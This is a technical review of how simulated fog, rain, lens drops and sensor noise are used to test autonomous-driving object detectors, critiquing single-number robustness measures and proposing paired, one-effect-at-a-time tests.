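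CARLA doesn't yet support the full OpenSCENARIO standard. According to *OpenSCENARIO Support*, CARLA's ScenarioRunner supports version 1.0, which predates the switch from a 0-to-1 scale for precipitation intensity to mm/h. ScenarioRunner can set the weather at the start of a scenario but can't change it while the scenario runs, so a car can't drive into a shower.

### What "realistic" should mean

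A weather simulation used to test a detector should cause the same errors as real weather. When people call a simulated image realistic, however, they often mean that it looks right, or they may mean that its statistics, such as the average colour of the fog, match those of real photographs.

Simulated fog can give a detector the same overall score as real fog while causing different errors. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 100 cars in real fog, nearly all of them more than 60 m away. In simulated fog it also misses 40, but they are spread evenly over all distances. Recall is 60% in both cases, but an engineer who trusted the simulation would spend time on nearby misses that rarely happen on the road and would underestimate how many distant cars the detector misses.

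A direct test of simulated weather needs three versions of the same scene. A researcher records fixed targets in dry air, then in real rain or fog of a measured density, and finally adds simulated weather of that density to the dry recording. The same detector runs on the real and simulated versions. If it misses 40 of 100 cars in each version and the two sets of misses are unrelated, it will miss about 16 of the same cars in both by chance. With a good simulation, the overlap should be much larger, and recall at each distance and false alarms should be similar. A test hall such as the one in Ingolstadt would make this practical, because the targets and camera can stay in place while the weather changes.

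Repeating the test with several detectors would be worthwhile, since a simulation might reproduce one detector's errors by luck. A simulation that doesn't match any score exactly can still help someone choose between detectors if it ranks them in the same order as real weather does.

Researchers more often train a detector on simulated weather and check whether it improves in real weather. The result matters in practice, but it's weaker evidence of realism. The detector can improve because odd-looking images add variety to its training, or fail to improve despite realistic images because the real test images come from other cameras and roads.

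### Fog that people preferred

Mohamed and Huang tested both appearance and transfer with Clear2Fog, their program for adding fog to photographs. They showed 22 non-experts two foggy versions of each of 20 KITTI street scenes, one from Clear2Fog and one from an older dataset, Multifog KITTI. Both versions of a scene had the same visual range, between 20 and 80 m. The participants chose Clear2Fog as more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons.

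Clear2Fog produces fog that has more natural colours and properly covers the sky and distant buildings. To set the fog's colour, the program estimates the airlight from parts of the scene more than 1,000 m away, usually the sky. It then limits the airlight's brightness to a range taken from photographs of real fog (0.64 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1) and uses the same value for red, green and blue. As a result, the fog also matches real photographs on one image statistic.

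To test detection, Mohamed and Huang trained a Faster R-CNN detector on one type of synthetic fog, then trained it further on real fog images and tested it on other real fog images. The table gives the average mAP and its standard deviation over repeated training runs.

| Synthetic fog used before the real images | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| None | 0.255 ± 0.002 |
| Clear2Fog, 50 m | 0.259 ± 0.011 |
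| Clear2Fog, 20 to 80 m | 0.272 ± 0.014 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.279 ± 0.011 |

People overwhelmingly preferred Clear2Fog's fog, but it gave no measurable advantage in detection. The fog they had rejected gave the highest average score, although its lead over Clear2Fog's mixed fog is too small to count as a real difference.

The two experiments compared slightly different images. In the detection test, both kinds of fog used the same distance estimates, so they differed mainly in the airlight. The participants also saw Multifog KITTI's errors in distance, which can leave the sky free of fog. Still, Mohamed and Huang's explanation is convincing. People judge the colour and consistency of the whole picture, so a bluish sky looks wrong to them. A detector depends on the features that identify an object, such as the outline of a car, which a bluish sky hardly changes.

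Conversely, simulated fog without sensor noise, like FogDrive's, may look perfect to a person but make distant cars too easy for a detector to find.

### Does training on synthetic fog help in real fog?

In the larger experiment with Waymo photographs, Mohamed and Huang's detectors trained on foggy images beat the one trained on clear images in synthetic fog but not in real fog. The results with KITTI photographs were similar, and detectors scored 0.060 mAP in real fog whether they were trained on clear images or on Multifog KITTI. Choosing a training method by its score in synthetic fog would therefore have meant picking one that didn't help in real fog.

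A claim about saving data has the same problem. Mohamed and Huang found that training on 75% of the images with mixed fog densities usually worked about as well as training on all of them with a single density. Three of their four comparisons showed no significant difference, but each had only three training runs per method, too few to show that the methods are equal. The training and test fog were both synthetic. On real fog, the detector trained on the full mixed-density set did worst of the three Waymo detectors.

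Training on synthetic fog might still be useful before training on real fog. Mohamed and Huang tried this with the large Waymo dataset and several learning rates, which set how much the network's weights change at each training step.

| First stage | mAP in real fog, default learning rate | mAP in real fog, ten times the default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.255 | n/a |
| Clear2Fog, 150 m | 0.245 | 0.257 |
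| Clear2Fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.249 | 0.261 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.236 | 0.267 |

All three kinds of synthetic fog made the detector worse at the default rate and slightly better at ten times that rate. The paper's abstract attributes a gain of up to 0.0117 to Clear2Fog's data, but that gain came from Multifog KITTI. Clear2Fog's best gain was 0.0057, about 2% of the score.

Even this small gain may not come from the fog. The detector without a first training stage appears to have been trained only at the default learning rate, while the others were trained at several, and the best rate was chosen from results on the test images. No detector had a first training stage on the clear versions of the same photographs, so the effect of the fog can't be separated from the effect of training on more street images.

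### Generative editing in CARLA and on real roads

Gurbindo and colleagues tested edited images in two settings. In the first, they trained detectors on CARLA frames, either all clear or with 60% edited to show rain, fog or night, and tested them in CARLA's own weather. In the second, they trained detectors on clear photographs from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, either all unedited or half edited, and tested them on real bad weather from ACDC. The table gives mAP@0.5.

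| Test images | YOLOv10 medium, clear training | YOLOv10 medium, with edited images | Faster R-CNN, clear training | Faster R-CNN, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, clear | 0.536 | 0.550 | 0.881 | 0.838 |
| CARLA, fog | 0.395 | 0.493 | 0.635 | 0.781 |
| CARLA, rain | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Real, clear | 0.375 | 0.372 | 0.635 | 0.728 |
| Real, fog | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.429 | 0.449 |
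| Real, rain | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.348 | 0.375 |

Training on the edited images recovered 70% of the performance YOLOv10 lost in CARLA's fog and 59% of what Faster R-CNN lost. This is more impressive than FogDrive's recovery in one respect, because the training and test fog came from different programs. But on real roads, YOLOv10 did not improve in fog and did slightly worse in rain. A smaller YOLOv10 model's score fell from 0.207 to 0.186 in real fog.

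Faster R-CNN improved on real images, but it improved most in clear weather, by 0.093, compared with 0.020 in fog and 0.027 in rain. This suggests that the extra variety in the edited images made it a better detector in general. If the images had mainly helped it handle fog and rain, the gains should have been largest in those conditions.

The real test was also harder because BDD100K and ACDC have different cameras and roads, while CARLA's training and test frames came from the same simulator. Some of the difference in results between the two settings may come from the cameras and roads rather than from unrealistic fog. Gurbindo and colleagues also note that their YOLO models did poorly on real images even in clear weather, and suggest that their training needs more work.

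### How small the real test sets are

Each real weather condition in that experiment had 250 test images. Gurbindo and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling these images 1,000 times. For Faster R-CNN in fog, the standard deviation was 0.017, barely smaller than the gain of 0.020. Resampling the test images also doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

Mohamed and Huang's real fog set has 3,362 labelled objects, but only about 500 of them are in the final test split. If a detector finds half of those, its recall has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way from chance alone. Comparing two detectors on the same images removes some of this uncertainty, but gains of a point or less in mAP remain doubtful.

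XWOD, by Chen and colleagues, is larger than the older collections they list, with 10,010 real images and 42,924 labelled objects in seven conditions. RTTS has 4,322 images, ACDC has 4,006 and DAWN has 1,000. ACDC and DAWN each cover four conditions.

More than half of XWOD's images show flooding, while only 306 show fog and 665 show heavy rain. If the test portion has the same mix, it contains about 63 fog images with some 340 objects, so recall in fog has a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points. One detector found only half as large a share of objects in fog as in rain, a gap that is probably too wide to be chance. But cars make up 85% of the labelled objects in snow and 38% in floods, so a difference in score between conditions isn't purely an effect of the weather.

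Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on real bad weather carries over to other datasets. A medium-sized YOLOv8 trained only on XWOD reached 63.0% mAP@0.5 on RTTS and 59.9% on DAWN, compared with published results of 40.4% and 32.8%. These gains are much larger than either synthetic method achieved on real images. However, as Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison isn't a fair measure of what real training images add, because the earlier results came from other detectors with other training data and test procedures.

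XWOD can't show whether a simulation causes the same detection errors as real weather either. Its images come from online videos, photo archives and dashcams, and its labels name the type of weather but don't give the visual range or rain rate. A researcher who simulates fog with a visual range of 100 m therefore can't use the labels to find real photographs of equally dense fog for comparison.

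## Why one noise parameter hides the cause of failure

Some tests of driving systems represent fog, rain and darkness with a single number, such as the strength of random noise, which is even less precise than XWOD's labels. If the system's score falls, an engineer can't tell from such a test whether to retrain the detector, wipe the lens or make the car drive more slowly.

### Noise, severity scales and error models

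Some researchers add noise to a system's input instead of simulating weather. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) lists rain, fog and lens flare as causes of unreliable input to a car. To test robustness, it adds Gaussian noise of one adjustable strength, σ, to the driving program's observations in 500 recorded traffic scenarios. *Parameterized Decision-making with Multi-modal Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) models normal weather, rain, fog and night by changing the observed features by 3% to 18%. In rain, for example, its traffic-light detection has an average error rate of 13%.

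Other researchers simulate each kind of weather separately but rate them all on one severity scale. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models that drive, sets rain, fog and other faults to "easy", "mid" or "hard". For the laser scanner, hard rain has a rate of 7.29 and hard fog has a value of 0.06. If the units are mm/h and per metre, the visual range in the hard fog is 50 m. By the formula Halder and colleagues used, the visual range through the veil in the hard rain is about 2.5 km, so the "hard" fog is much harder to see through than the "hard" rain.

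One severity label can also cover several changes. In *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), a benchmark for models that outline objects in bad weather, heavier rain has both denser streaks and a stronger veil. If a model does worse in "heavy" rain, either could be the reason.

Simulations sometimes use one weather effect to imitate another. *Worsening Perception* (2021), a study for a self-driving racing car, simulated drops on the lens with the droplets from an image library's fog effect and controlled their visibility with a number from 0 to 1. The researchers removed the effect's blur, although real drops on a driving camera's lens do blur the view, and judged the result by eye.

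A perception error model replaces both the camera and the detector. The simulator has a list of all vehicles and pedestrians with their true positions. The error model removes some objects from this list, shifts others, and passes the altered list to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. In the simplest case, one miss rate controls how many objects disappear. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) removes objects at random in this way, and separately tests false alarms and errors in position, direction, speed and size.

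Some simulation studies keep the effects separate. *DeepQTest* (2023), a tool that generates driving tests, sets cloudiness, rain, fog and wetness individually, at levels based on real weather records.

### The argument in five steps

The case against using one number runs as follows:

1. Fog, rain, lens drops and sensor noise affect different distances, different parts of the image and different lengths of time.
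2. They can still lower an average score by the same amount.
3. The score alone therefore doesn't identify the cause.
4. Different causes need different remedies.
5. A test based on one number can therefore pass an unsafe system or suggest the wrong remedy.

The claim in the last step is only that this can happen, so one sound example is enough to establish it. Showing that it happens often would take much more evidence.

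Fog, drops on the lens and sensor noise usually degrade an image in different ways. Fog removes contrast mainly from distant objects, a drop on the lens covers the same part of the image however far away the objects behind it are, and most sensor noise changes from frame to frame. But the veil of falling rain behaves like very thin fog, and fixed-pattern noise stays in one place, as a drop does.

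Effects can also combine so that a miss has no single cause. In the earlier example of a car in fog at dusk, removing either the fog or the low light would have prevented the miss.

### Three causes with the same recall

Suppose 100 cars are in view of a camera, ten at each 10 m step from 10 to 100 m away. In fog, the detector finds every car up to 50 m away and none beyond.

On a clear day, a large drop on the lens hides half of the cars in the image, five at each distance. The detector finds all the others. On a dim evening with a clean lens, every car is so faint that the detector has a 50% chance of finding it in each frame. Real noise would hide small, dark cars more often than large, bright ones, but equal chances keep the example simple.

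| | Fog | Lens drop | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for all cars | 50% | 50% | About 50% |
| Recall up to 50 m | 100% | 50% | About 50% |
| Recall beyond 50 m | 0% | 50% | About 50% |
| Recall in the area the drop covers | 50% | 0% | About 50% |
| Recall in the rest of the image | 50% | 100% | About 50% |
| Missed cars that the detector misses again in the next frame | Nearly all | Nearly all | About half |

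A car can drive safely in this fog if it goes slowly enough. At 50 km/h, with one second to react and braking at 7 m/s², it stops within about 28 m, well short of the 50 m at which it detects other cars. Slowing down helps much less with the drop on the lens, which can hide a car 15 m ahead. On the dim evening, the detector finds a car 15 m ahead in about half of the frames, so a tracker can often fill in the missed frames.

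A tester might replace all three conditions with noise strong enough to reduce recall to 50%. The planner would have to handle cars that flicker in and out of detection at every distance, but never a nearby car that stays hidden for a full second. A planner that passes this test could still hit a car hidden by a raindrop.

### How long a miss lasts

If a detector has a 50% chance of missing an object in each frame and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m. But if a drop on the lens covers the object for that whole time, the detector can miss it in all ten frames.

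The 0.1% figure applies to one particular set of ten frames. Over a minute, or 1,800 frames, a run of at least ten independent misses is slightly more likely than not. So independent misses can also cause long gaps, though much less often than a drop does.

A two-state Markov chain can represent misses of different lengths. In each frame, the object is either detected or missed, and its state in the next frame depends only on its current state. The chain has two parameters, the probability that a detected object stays detected and the probability, q, that a missed object stays missed. If the two are equal, long-run recall is 50% and the probability of missing the object in all of ten given consecutive frames is 0.5 × q⁹.

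| Chance that a miss continues (q) | Average length of a miss | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 19% |
| 99% | 100 frames | 46% |

Recall is the same in every row, but the chance of missing the object for a third of a second differs by a factor of more than 400.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used such a chain in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* to test how missed detections affect driving. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and had its car follow another vehicle to a red light. They varied the share of time in which Apollo received the lead vehicle's position and, separately, the average length of the gaps in that data, up to 10 seconds.

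The car avoided a collision more often as the detection rate rose, but only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short.

Frequent, brief errors were easy for the planner to handle when the car was following another vehicle, but dangerous when a pedestrian was about to cross the car's path. In the pedestrian scenario, the system detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to recognise them as the same person as before. When this happened in nearly half of the frames, the planner could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

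So neither the miss rate nor the longest gap is enough to measure safety in every situation. Piazzoni and colleagues chose these errors by hand instead of measuring them in bad weather, and they tested only one planner. Their experiments show that the timing of errors can matter, but do not establish how long misses last in real rain or fog.

### Equal scores in a real experiment

The second step of the argument rests on experimental data. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that plans a path and explains its decision in words. They altered the camera images in 1,996 recorded driving scenarios and compared the model's outputs before and after.

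On unaltered images, the planned path differed from the true one by 2.00 m on average over the next 6.4 seconds. The table shows how much each of four alterations increased this error. It also shows the share of scenarios in which the new path moved more than 5 m from the original plan, by the paper's measure, and the share in which the explanation's wording changed.

| Alteration | Extra error | Path moved by more than 5 m | Explanation changed |
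|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog (about 500 m visibility) | 0.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Brightness reduced to 40% | 0.05 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 m | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Heavy fog (about 100 m visibility) | 0.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |

Light fog and reduced brightness caused almost the same extra error, but reduced brightness changed the path substantially in nearly three times as many scenarios, so a second measure distinguishes them. Even three measures don't reliably distinguish heavy fog from moderate noise, because the two have similar values on all three.

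Priyadershi and Frtunikj also fitted a straight line to the results for four noise levels and suggest using it to assess deployment risk. Each increase of 10 in σ adds about 0.05 m of error. Heavy fog causes the same average error as noise with a σ of about 35, but if a tester replaced the fog with that noise, the model might make its large errors in different scenarios.

Late detection can be mistaken for a weather problem even in good weather. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that, of several weather settings, fog density and the height of the sun affected detection most. But in one difficult scenario with no cloud, rain or fog, an obstruction delayed detection and caused the study's group of models to produce conflicting predictions.

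The third step needs a qualification, because a tester who controls the weather may already know the cause. With paired frames such as FogDrive's, the tester can tell from one score that fog reduced recall, but not how it did so. It took a second detector, trained on foggy images, to show that most of the loss in FogDrive's dense fog came from distribution shift.

The third step needs no qualification if noise was used in place of weather effects, if several effects changed at once (as in CARLA's presets), or if the errors come from ordinary driving.

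### A remedy for noise can make fog worse

Merging the causes of failure into one noise parameter can do harm because a remedy for one cause may not fix another. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence of this in networks that label a whole image, for example as "truck" or "ship", instead of drawing boxes around objects.

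Any image is a sum of fine and coarse patterns. Fine patterns, such as grain and sharp edges, change quickly from pixel to pixel, while coarse ones, such as a smooth gradient across the sky, change slowly. Gaussian noise affects both equally, but fog changes mostly the coarse ones.

Training a network on noisy images makes it rely less on fine patterns and more on coarse ones. Yin and colleagues found that such training improved accuracy on noisy images and many blurred ones but reduced it in simulated fog and at low contrast. A related method, which trains the network on images with small changes designed to fool it, reduced accuracy at the lowest contrast from 86% to 55%.

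They then tried noise that resembled fog more closely. They measured how much simulated fog changed each coarse and fine pattern on average, then generated random noise with the same strengths. Training on this "fog noise" still made the network worse in fog.

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 91% |
| 3 | 94% | 81% |
| 5 | 74% | 46% |

Training on noise can therefore hurt performance in fog, even when the noise matches fog on an average statistic. One likely reason is that fog systematically weakens the contrast already in an image, while noise adds new random patterns. The images were only 32 pixels square and the fog was artificial, so the size of the loss may differ for a car's detector.

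*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also reports that training on noise helps against noise and blur, but that robustness to fog, haze and low contrast is harder to achieve.

Some remedies work for several causes. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a training method that combines many kinds of image changes, improved accuracy on nearly all the types of damage they tested. The fourth step is therefore too strong, since different causes don't always need different remedies. The conclusion still follows from the weaker claim that a remedy for one cause may fail or do harm with another.

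Even a remedy that does no harm in bad weather can reduce performance in good weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* cites a detector that uses a camera and a laser scanner. Training it on clear and foggy scenes recovered about 63% of its loss in fog but reduced its clear-weather performance by about 8%. If wet lenses had caused most of the misses, an engineer who chose this training would lose clear-weather performance without fixing the main problem.

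The errors chosen for a test can also favour a particular remedy. *Parameterized Decision-making with Multi-modal Perception for Autonomous Driving* compared its driving system with a version that ignored past observations. In normal weather, rain, fog and at night, the full system spent less time within 4 seconds of a possible collision. If the test drew new random errors at each moment, past observations would help average them out. Past observations would help less with a car that a drop on the lens had hidden for a second, and not at all with a car that fog had hidden since it came into range.

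### The Weather Robustness Index

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* combines a detector's results in several conditions into one score, the Weather Robustness Index (WRI). The index is the detector's average mAP@0.5 in fog, rain, snow and at night, divided by its mAP@0.5 in clear weather. A score of 1 means that the average equals the clear-weather result.

The clear images came from BDD100K and the others from ACDC. The table gives the mAP of three of the study's five detectors.

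| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | WRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.317 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.470 | 0.278 | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.211 | 0.104 | 0.69 |

Faster R-CNN has the highest WRI of the five detectors, and the study rates it "moderately robust". It rates YOLO11m "moderately weak", although YOLO11m has a higher mAP in every condition, including fog, rain, snow and night. The index divides by the clear-weather score, so a detector with a low clear-weather score can rank first even if its bad-weather scores are also low.

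The average also hides how uneven the losses are. YOLO11m keeps all of its clear-weather score in fog, 76% in rain and in snow, and 46% at night. A detector that kept 75% in each condition would have the same index but perform much better at night.

Even the score for a single condition hides differences between object classes. The next table shows the share of its clear-weather AP that YOLO11m lost for each class. The study records any improvement as zero loss.

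| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| Bus | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| Truck | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% |
| Person | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Average score (mAP) | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |

Rain and snow both reduced mAP by 24%, but rain affected the detection of people more than snow did, while snow had the greater effect on the detection of trucks. In fog, AP for people fell by 10%, but mAP did not fall because scores for buses and trucks rose. The fog images contained only 23 buses, but mAP gives each class equal weight, so those buses determined a quarter of the score.

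The study says its design isolates the loss caused by changed conditions, but BDD100K and ACDC also differ in their cameras and roads. Higher scores in fog than in clear weather suggest that the ACDC images were easier in some other way.

The study also calculated expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a detector's confidence scores and the share of its boxes that are correct. For YOLO11m, this error was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so its confidence was slightly more accurate at night, even though its mAP was less than half as high. The measure includes only the boxes a detector reports, so missed pedestrians don't affect it, and a car couldn't have used it to tell that detection was worse at night.

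The study publishes all the separate results, and readers who use those instead of the index avoid most of these problems.

### What perception error models do well

Perception error models need much less computation than camera simulations. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) estimates that rendering and processing images makes a simulation take about ten times as much computation. This matters most for rare failures. If a car crashes in one of every 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 100,000 runs to see ten crashes.

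The same paper argues that an error model only has to make the same errors as the real detector in the same situation, and doesn't need to produce realistic images. This is correct because a planner that receives the same list of objects will respond the same way whether or not the simulator rendered any images. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that an error model in CARLA reproduced the missed detections of a laser-scanner detector well, with less computation.

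"The same situation" is hard to describe. A model given an object's distance, type and degree of occlusion can learn that fog hides distant cars. But without the positions of the drops on the lens, it can only represent their effect as a higher average miss rate across the whole image.

Good error models have many more parameters than a single miss rate. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) divides the area around a car into 30° sectors and 10 m rings, with four levels of occlusion in each cell. For each combination, two numbers describe how detections start and stop, and five describe the position errors. With rings out to 100 m, this would give 480 combinations and 3,360 numbers. Some combinations have little data, so the method keeps neighbouring cells similar unless the data show a clear difference.

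They fitted the model to Apollo's detections on nuScenes recordings, then ran each of three simulated traffic situations 500 times. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car with only a front camera came within 1 m of them in 99.2% of runs. With a laser scanner, alone or combined with camera and radar, the car never came that close.

All three sets of sensors detected the pedestrian at similar rates. The camera-only car failed because it placed the pedestrian in the wrong position, so the planner did not predict the collision. Comparing only miss rates would have shown little difference between a car that almost always failed and two that never did. This result strongly supports using error models and separating the kinds of error within them.

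*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) separates sudden random jumps, continuous measurement noise and bounded errors that always fall in one direction. *CoPEM* (2022) uses one model for whether the car detects an object and another for the error in the object's estimated position. It uses a different pair of models for each condition, such as when the object is near or far away.

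Error models can also include weather. Piazzoni and colleagues' 2020 paper proposes making the errors depend on fog density or light level, or fitting separate models for day and night. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) mentions a model in which weather changes the errors in an object's position and class. In *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (2023), the chance of detecting an object depends on how much simulated fog covers it, though the fog thickens with distance in pixels instead of metres.

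Piazzoni and colleagues left weather for later work, and their 2023 model doesn't simulate false alarms. It also can't represent a miss that a rain streak causes in a single video frame, because it was fitted to nuScenes recordings, which people labelled only twice a second.

The model also gives each object its own chain of detections and misses. A drop that covers two pedestrians hides both at once, but separate chains would usually produce misses at different times. *EMPERROR* (2024) addresses part of this problem with a neural network that generates errors using the rest of the scene. It matched a real detector's precision and position errors more closely than simpler models did. It also reproduced errors that depend on other objects, such as two boxes for one car.

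### When one number is enough

A single number can be a useful warning that something is wrong. Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered images given to Alpamayo and found that its path moved by 21.8 m on average, by their measure, when its explanation changed, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. The link held across fog, noise, darkness and brightness, so a car might not need to identify the cause before driving more cautiously.

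But the researchers could detect a changed explanation only because they also had the unaltered image. A car in fog has no clear image of the same view, so it would need another way to tell that its explanation was unreliable. Slowing down is also only a partial response to a blocked lens.

A single number works well when only one thing can vary. If the fog is uniform and the camera and scenes stay the same, β is enough to describe how the test conditions change. Rain is harder to describe with one number. Xia and colleagues found that a rain field remained uneven under a single rain-rate setting. Adding noise of one strength is reasonable when the test is about noise itself, such as a comparison of two cameras at high gain.

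One number is also enough for a routine check of new software. If recall on a fixed set of images falls from 60% to 50% after an update, the developers know to investigate before releasing it, though they still have to find out which objects the detector now misses.

Saving compute is a good reason to use an error model when testing planners. Developers can use the model to search thousands of situations for dangerous ones, then render those few with full weather effects. An error model that includes distance and past misses is also mostly safe from the objection that it could pass an unsafe car, if someone has measured its errors in the weather concerned.

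An error model can't show an engineer which remedy to choose, because it starts with the detector's misses and calculates how the car responds to them. If it predicts a crash after the detector loses a pedestrian for one second, the prediction is the same whether fog, a drop on the lens or poor training caused the gap. The engineer has to return to the images to find out what to fix.

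## Tests that separate the causes of failure

An engineer can often find out why a detector missed an object by running it on the same scene several times and changing one thing between runs. FogDrive's paired frames allow this test for fog. The same test works for rain, lens drops, low light and sensor noise if the engineer can switch on each effect by itself.

### One effect at a time, then pairs

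A complete test could have six steps:

1. Record or render the scenes in clear air and label every object with its distance. Keep these labels in all later versions, so that an object the fog hides completely counts as a miss.
2. Repeat the clear scenes without changing anything. A few detections may differ because of small variations in light or traffic, and a weather effect has to be larger than this variation to mean anything.
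3. Add one effect at several strengths, with the camera's exposure fixed.
4. Add the effects in pairs.
5. Sort the missed objects by distance, by position in the image and by the number of consecutive frames in which the detector missed them.
6. Train a copy of the detector on altered scenes and test it on others. Misses that disappear were due to distribution shift.

CARLA's precipitation setting adds falling streaks and lens drops together, so a CARLA user has to draw at least one of them with other software in the third step.

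Other researchers can repeat the test only if they know how strong each effect was, in physical units.

| Effect | What to record |
|---|---|
| Fog | β per metre, and the distance at which the fog starts |
| Falling rain | Rain rate in mm/h, drop sizes and exposure time |
| Lens drops | Number, diameter and position of the drops, and their distance from the lens |
| Wet road | Area and depth of the water, and the position of lamps and the sun |
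| Low light and noise | Electrons per pixel, read noise and gain |

Testing effects in pairs matters because two effects together can cause a miss that neither causes alone, as fog and dim light did for the dark car in the earlier example. Changing one effect at a time would not have revealed that failure.

The size of such an interaction follows from four measurements:

interaction = recall with both − recall in fog − recall in dim light + recall in clear daylight

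Suppose recall is 90% in clear daylight, 70% in fog, 80% in dim light and 40% in fog and dim light together. If the two losses added up, recall with both would be 60%, so the interaction is 40 − 60 = −20 percentage points. A tester could instead assume that each effect removes a fixed share of the objects that would otherwise be detected, which predicts 62%, so a test report should state which rule it used.

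Testing effects in pairs requires far fewer versions of a scene than testing every combination. With six effects that are either on or off, the clear scene, the single effects and the pairs make 22 versions, compared with 64 for all combinations. If each effect can be off or at one of two strengths, the numbers are 73 and 729. Testing only up to pairs can miss a problem that appears only when three effects coincide, so it makes sense to add a few three-effect combinations that are common on the road, such as rain, darkness and a wet lens.

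Paired scenes also reduce the number of objects a test needs. Suppose a detector finds 320 of 400 cars in clear air and 270 in fog, because in fog it misses 60 cars it had found and finds 10 it had missed. If the two sets of scenes were unrelated, the drop of 12.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 6 points. With paired scenes, only the 70 cars whose result changed add to the uncertainty, and the margin shrinks to about 4 points. Both margins assume 400 separate cars. Hundreds of frames of the same few cars would give much less certainty.

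### Reading the pattern of misses

Each cause tends to leave its own pattern, but most patterns have more than one possible explanation.

| Pattern of misses | Likely cause | Another possible cause | How to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant objects all over the image, until the car gets closer | Fog or rain veil | Noise, which also hides small objects | Average 16 frames, which extends the range more if noise is the cause |
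| One area of the image, at every distance, for many frames | Lens drop | Glare from the sun or a lamp | Turn the car, because a drop stays in the same part of the image and glare moves |
| Scattered objects, for a frame or two | Rain streaks or sensor noise | Confidence scores close to the threshold | Repeat the scene in the same light without rain |
| Boxes that reach too far down, or a second vehicle below a real one | Reflections on a wet road | Badly placed boxes even on a dry road | Dry the road and keep the light the same |
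| One class, at every distance | Distribution shift | Too few examples of that class in the test | Train on images of the same weather and add test objects |

Fog and noise are the hardest to separate, because distant objects look both foggier and smaller. A simulator can vary the fog without changing an object's size in the image by placing a double-size copy of a car at twice the distance. The copy covers as many pixels as the original, but its light passes through twice as much fog. At β = 0.03 per metre, a car at 25 m keeps 47% of its contrast and the large copy at 50 m keeps 22%. If the detector finds both in clear air but only the nearer one in fog, size in the image can't be the reason it missed the copy.

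Testers should report the length of a miss in seconds or metres as well as frames, because ten frames last a third of a second at 30 frames per second but five seconds at 2 frames per second. They should count misses that are still going on when the recording ends separately, because the full length of those misses is unknown.

### Raising the weather until detection fails

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) looked for the level of severity at which a detector first fails, whereas most benchmarks test a few fixed levels. They started with a clear image and increased one effect from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5 percentage points, until the detector changed the object's class or moved its box too far. They then averaged this "first failure" level over 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO.

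One paper tested four detectors with seven effects from Automold, a program that adds weather to road photographs. A higher percentage means the detector lasted longer. The paper calls one of the detectors Detectron2, which is the name of a software library containing many detectors.

| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70% | 61% | 59% | 54% |
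| Rain | 62% | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| Snow | 37% | 15% | 19% | 13% |
| Shadow | 51% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Sun flare | 84% | 53% | 50% | 55% |
| Brightening | 100% | 25% | 24% | 17% |
| Darkening | 99% | 91% | 89% | 89% |

Faster R-CNN did best with every effect and averaged 72% overall, compared with 40 to 44% for the others. But only the best-recognised object in each image counted, and Faster R-CNN sometimes drew several boxes around one car, which could have given it more chances to keep a correct one.

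The method can rank detectors under one effect, but 40% rain and 54% fog have no common unit, so the average over all seven effects depends on how Automold's programmers scaled each one. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that someone has to convert the percentages into visual range and rainfall rate in mm/h before the results can be used to set a limit for driving.

They also suggest not relying on Faster R-CNN above 70% fog. That limit is too generous, because 70% is the average fog level at which detection first failed, and many images failed earlier. If the failures roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of 18 points means that about 5% of the images had already failed at 40% fog. For YOLOv11s, with a standard deviation of 28 points, about 5% would have failed by 16% fog.

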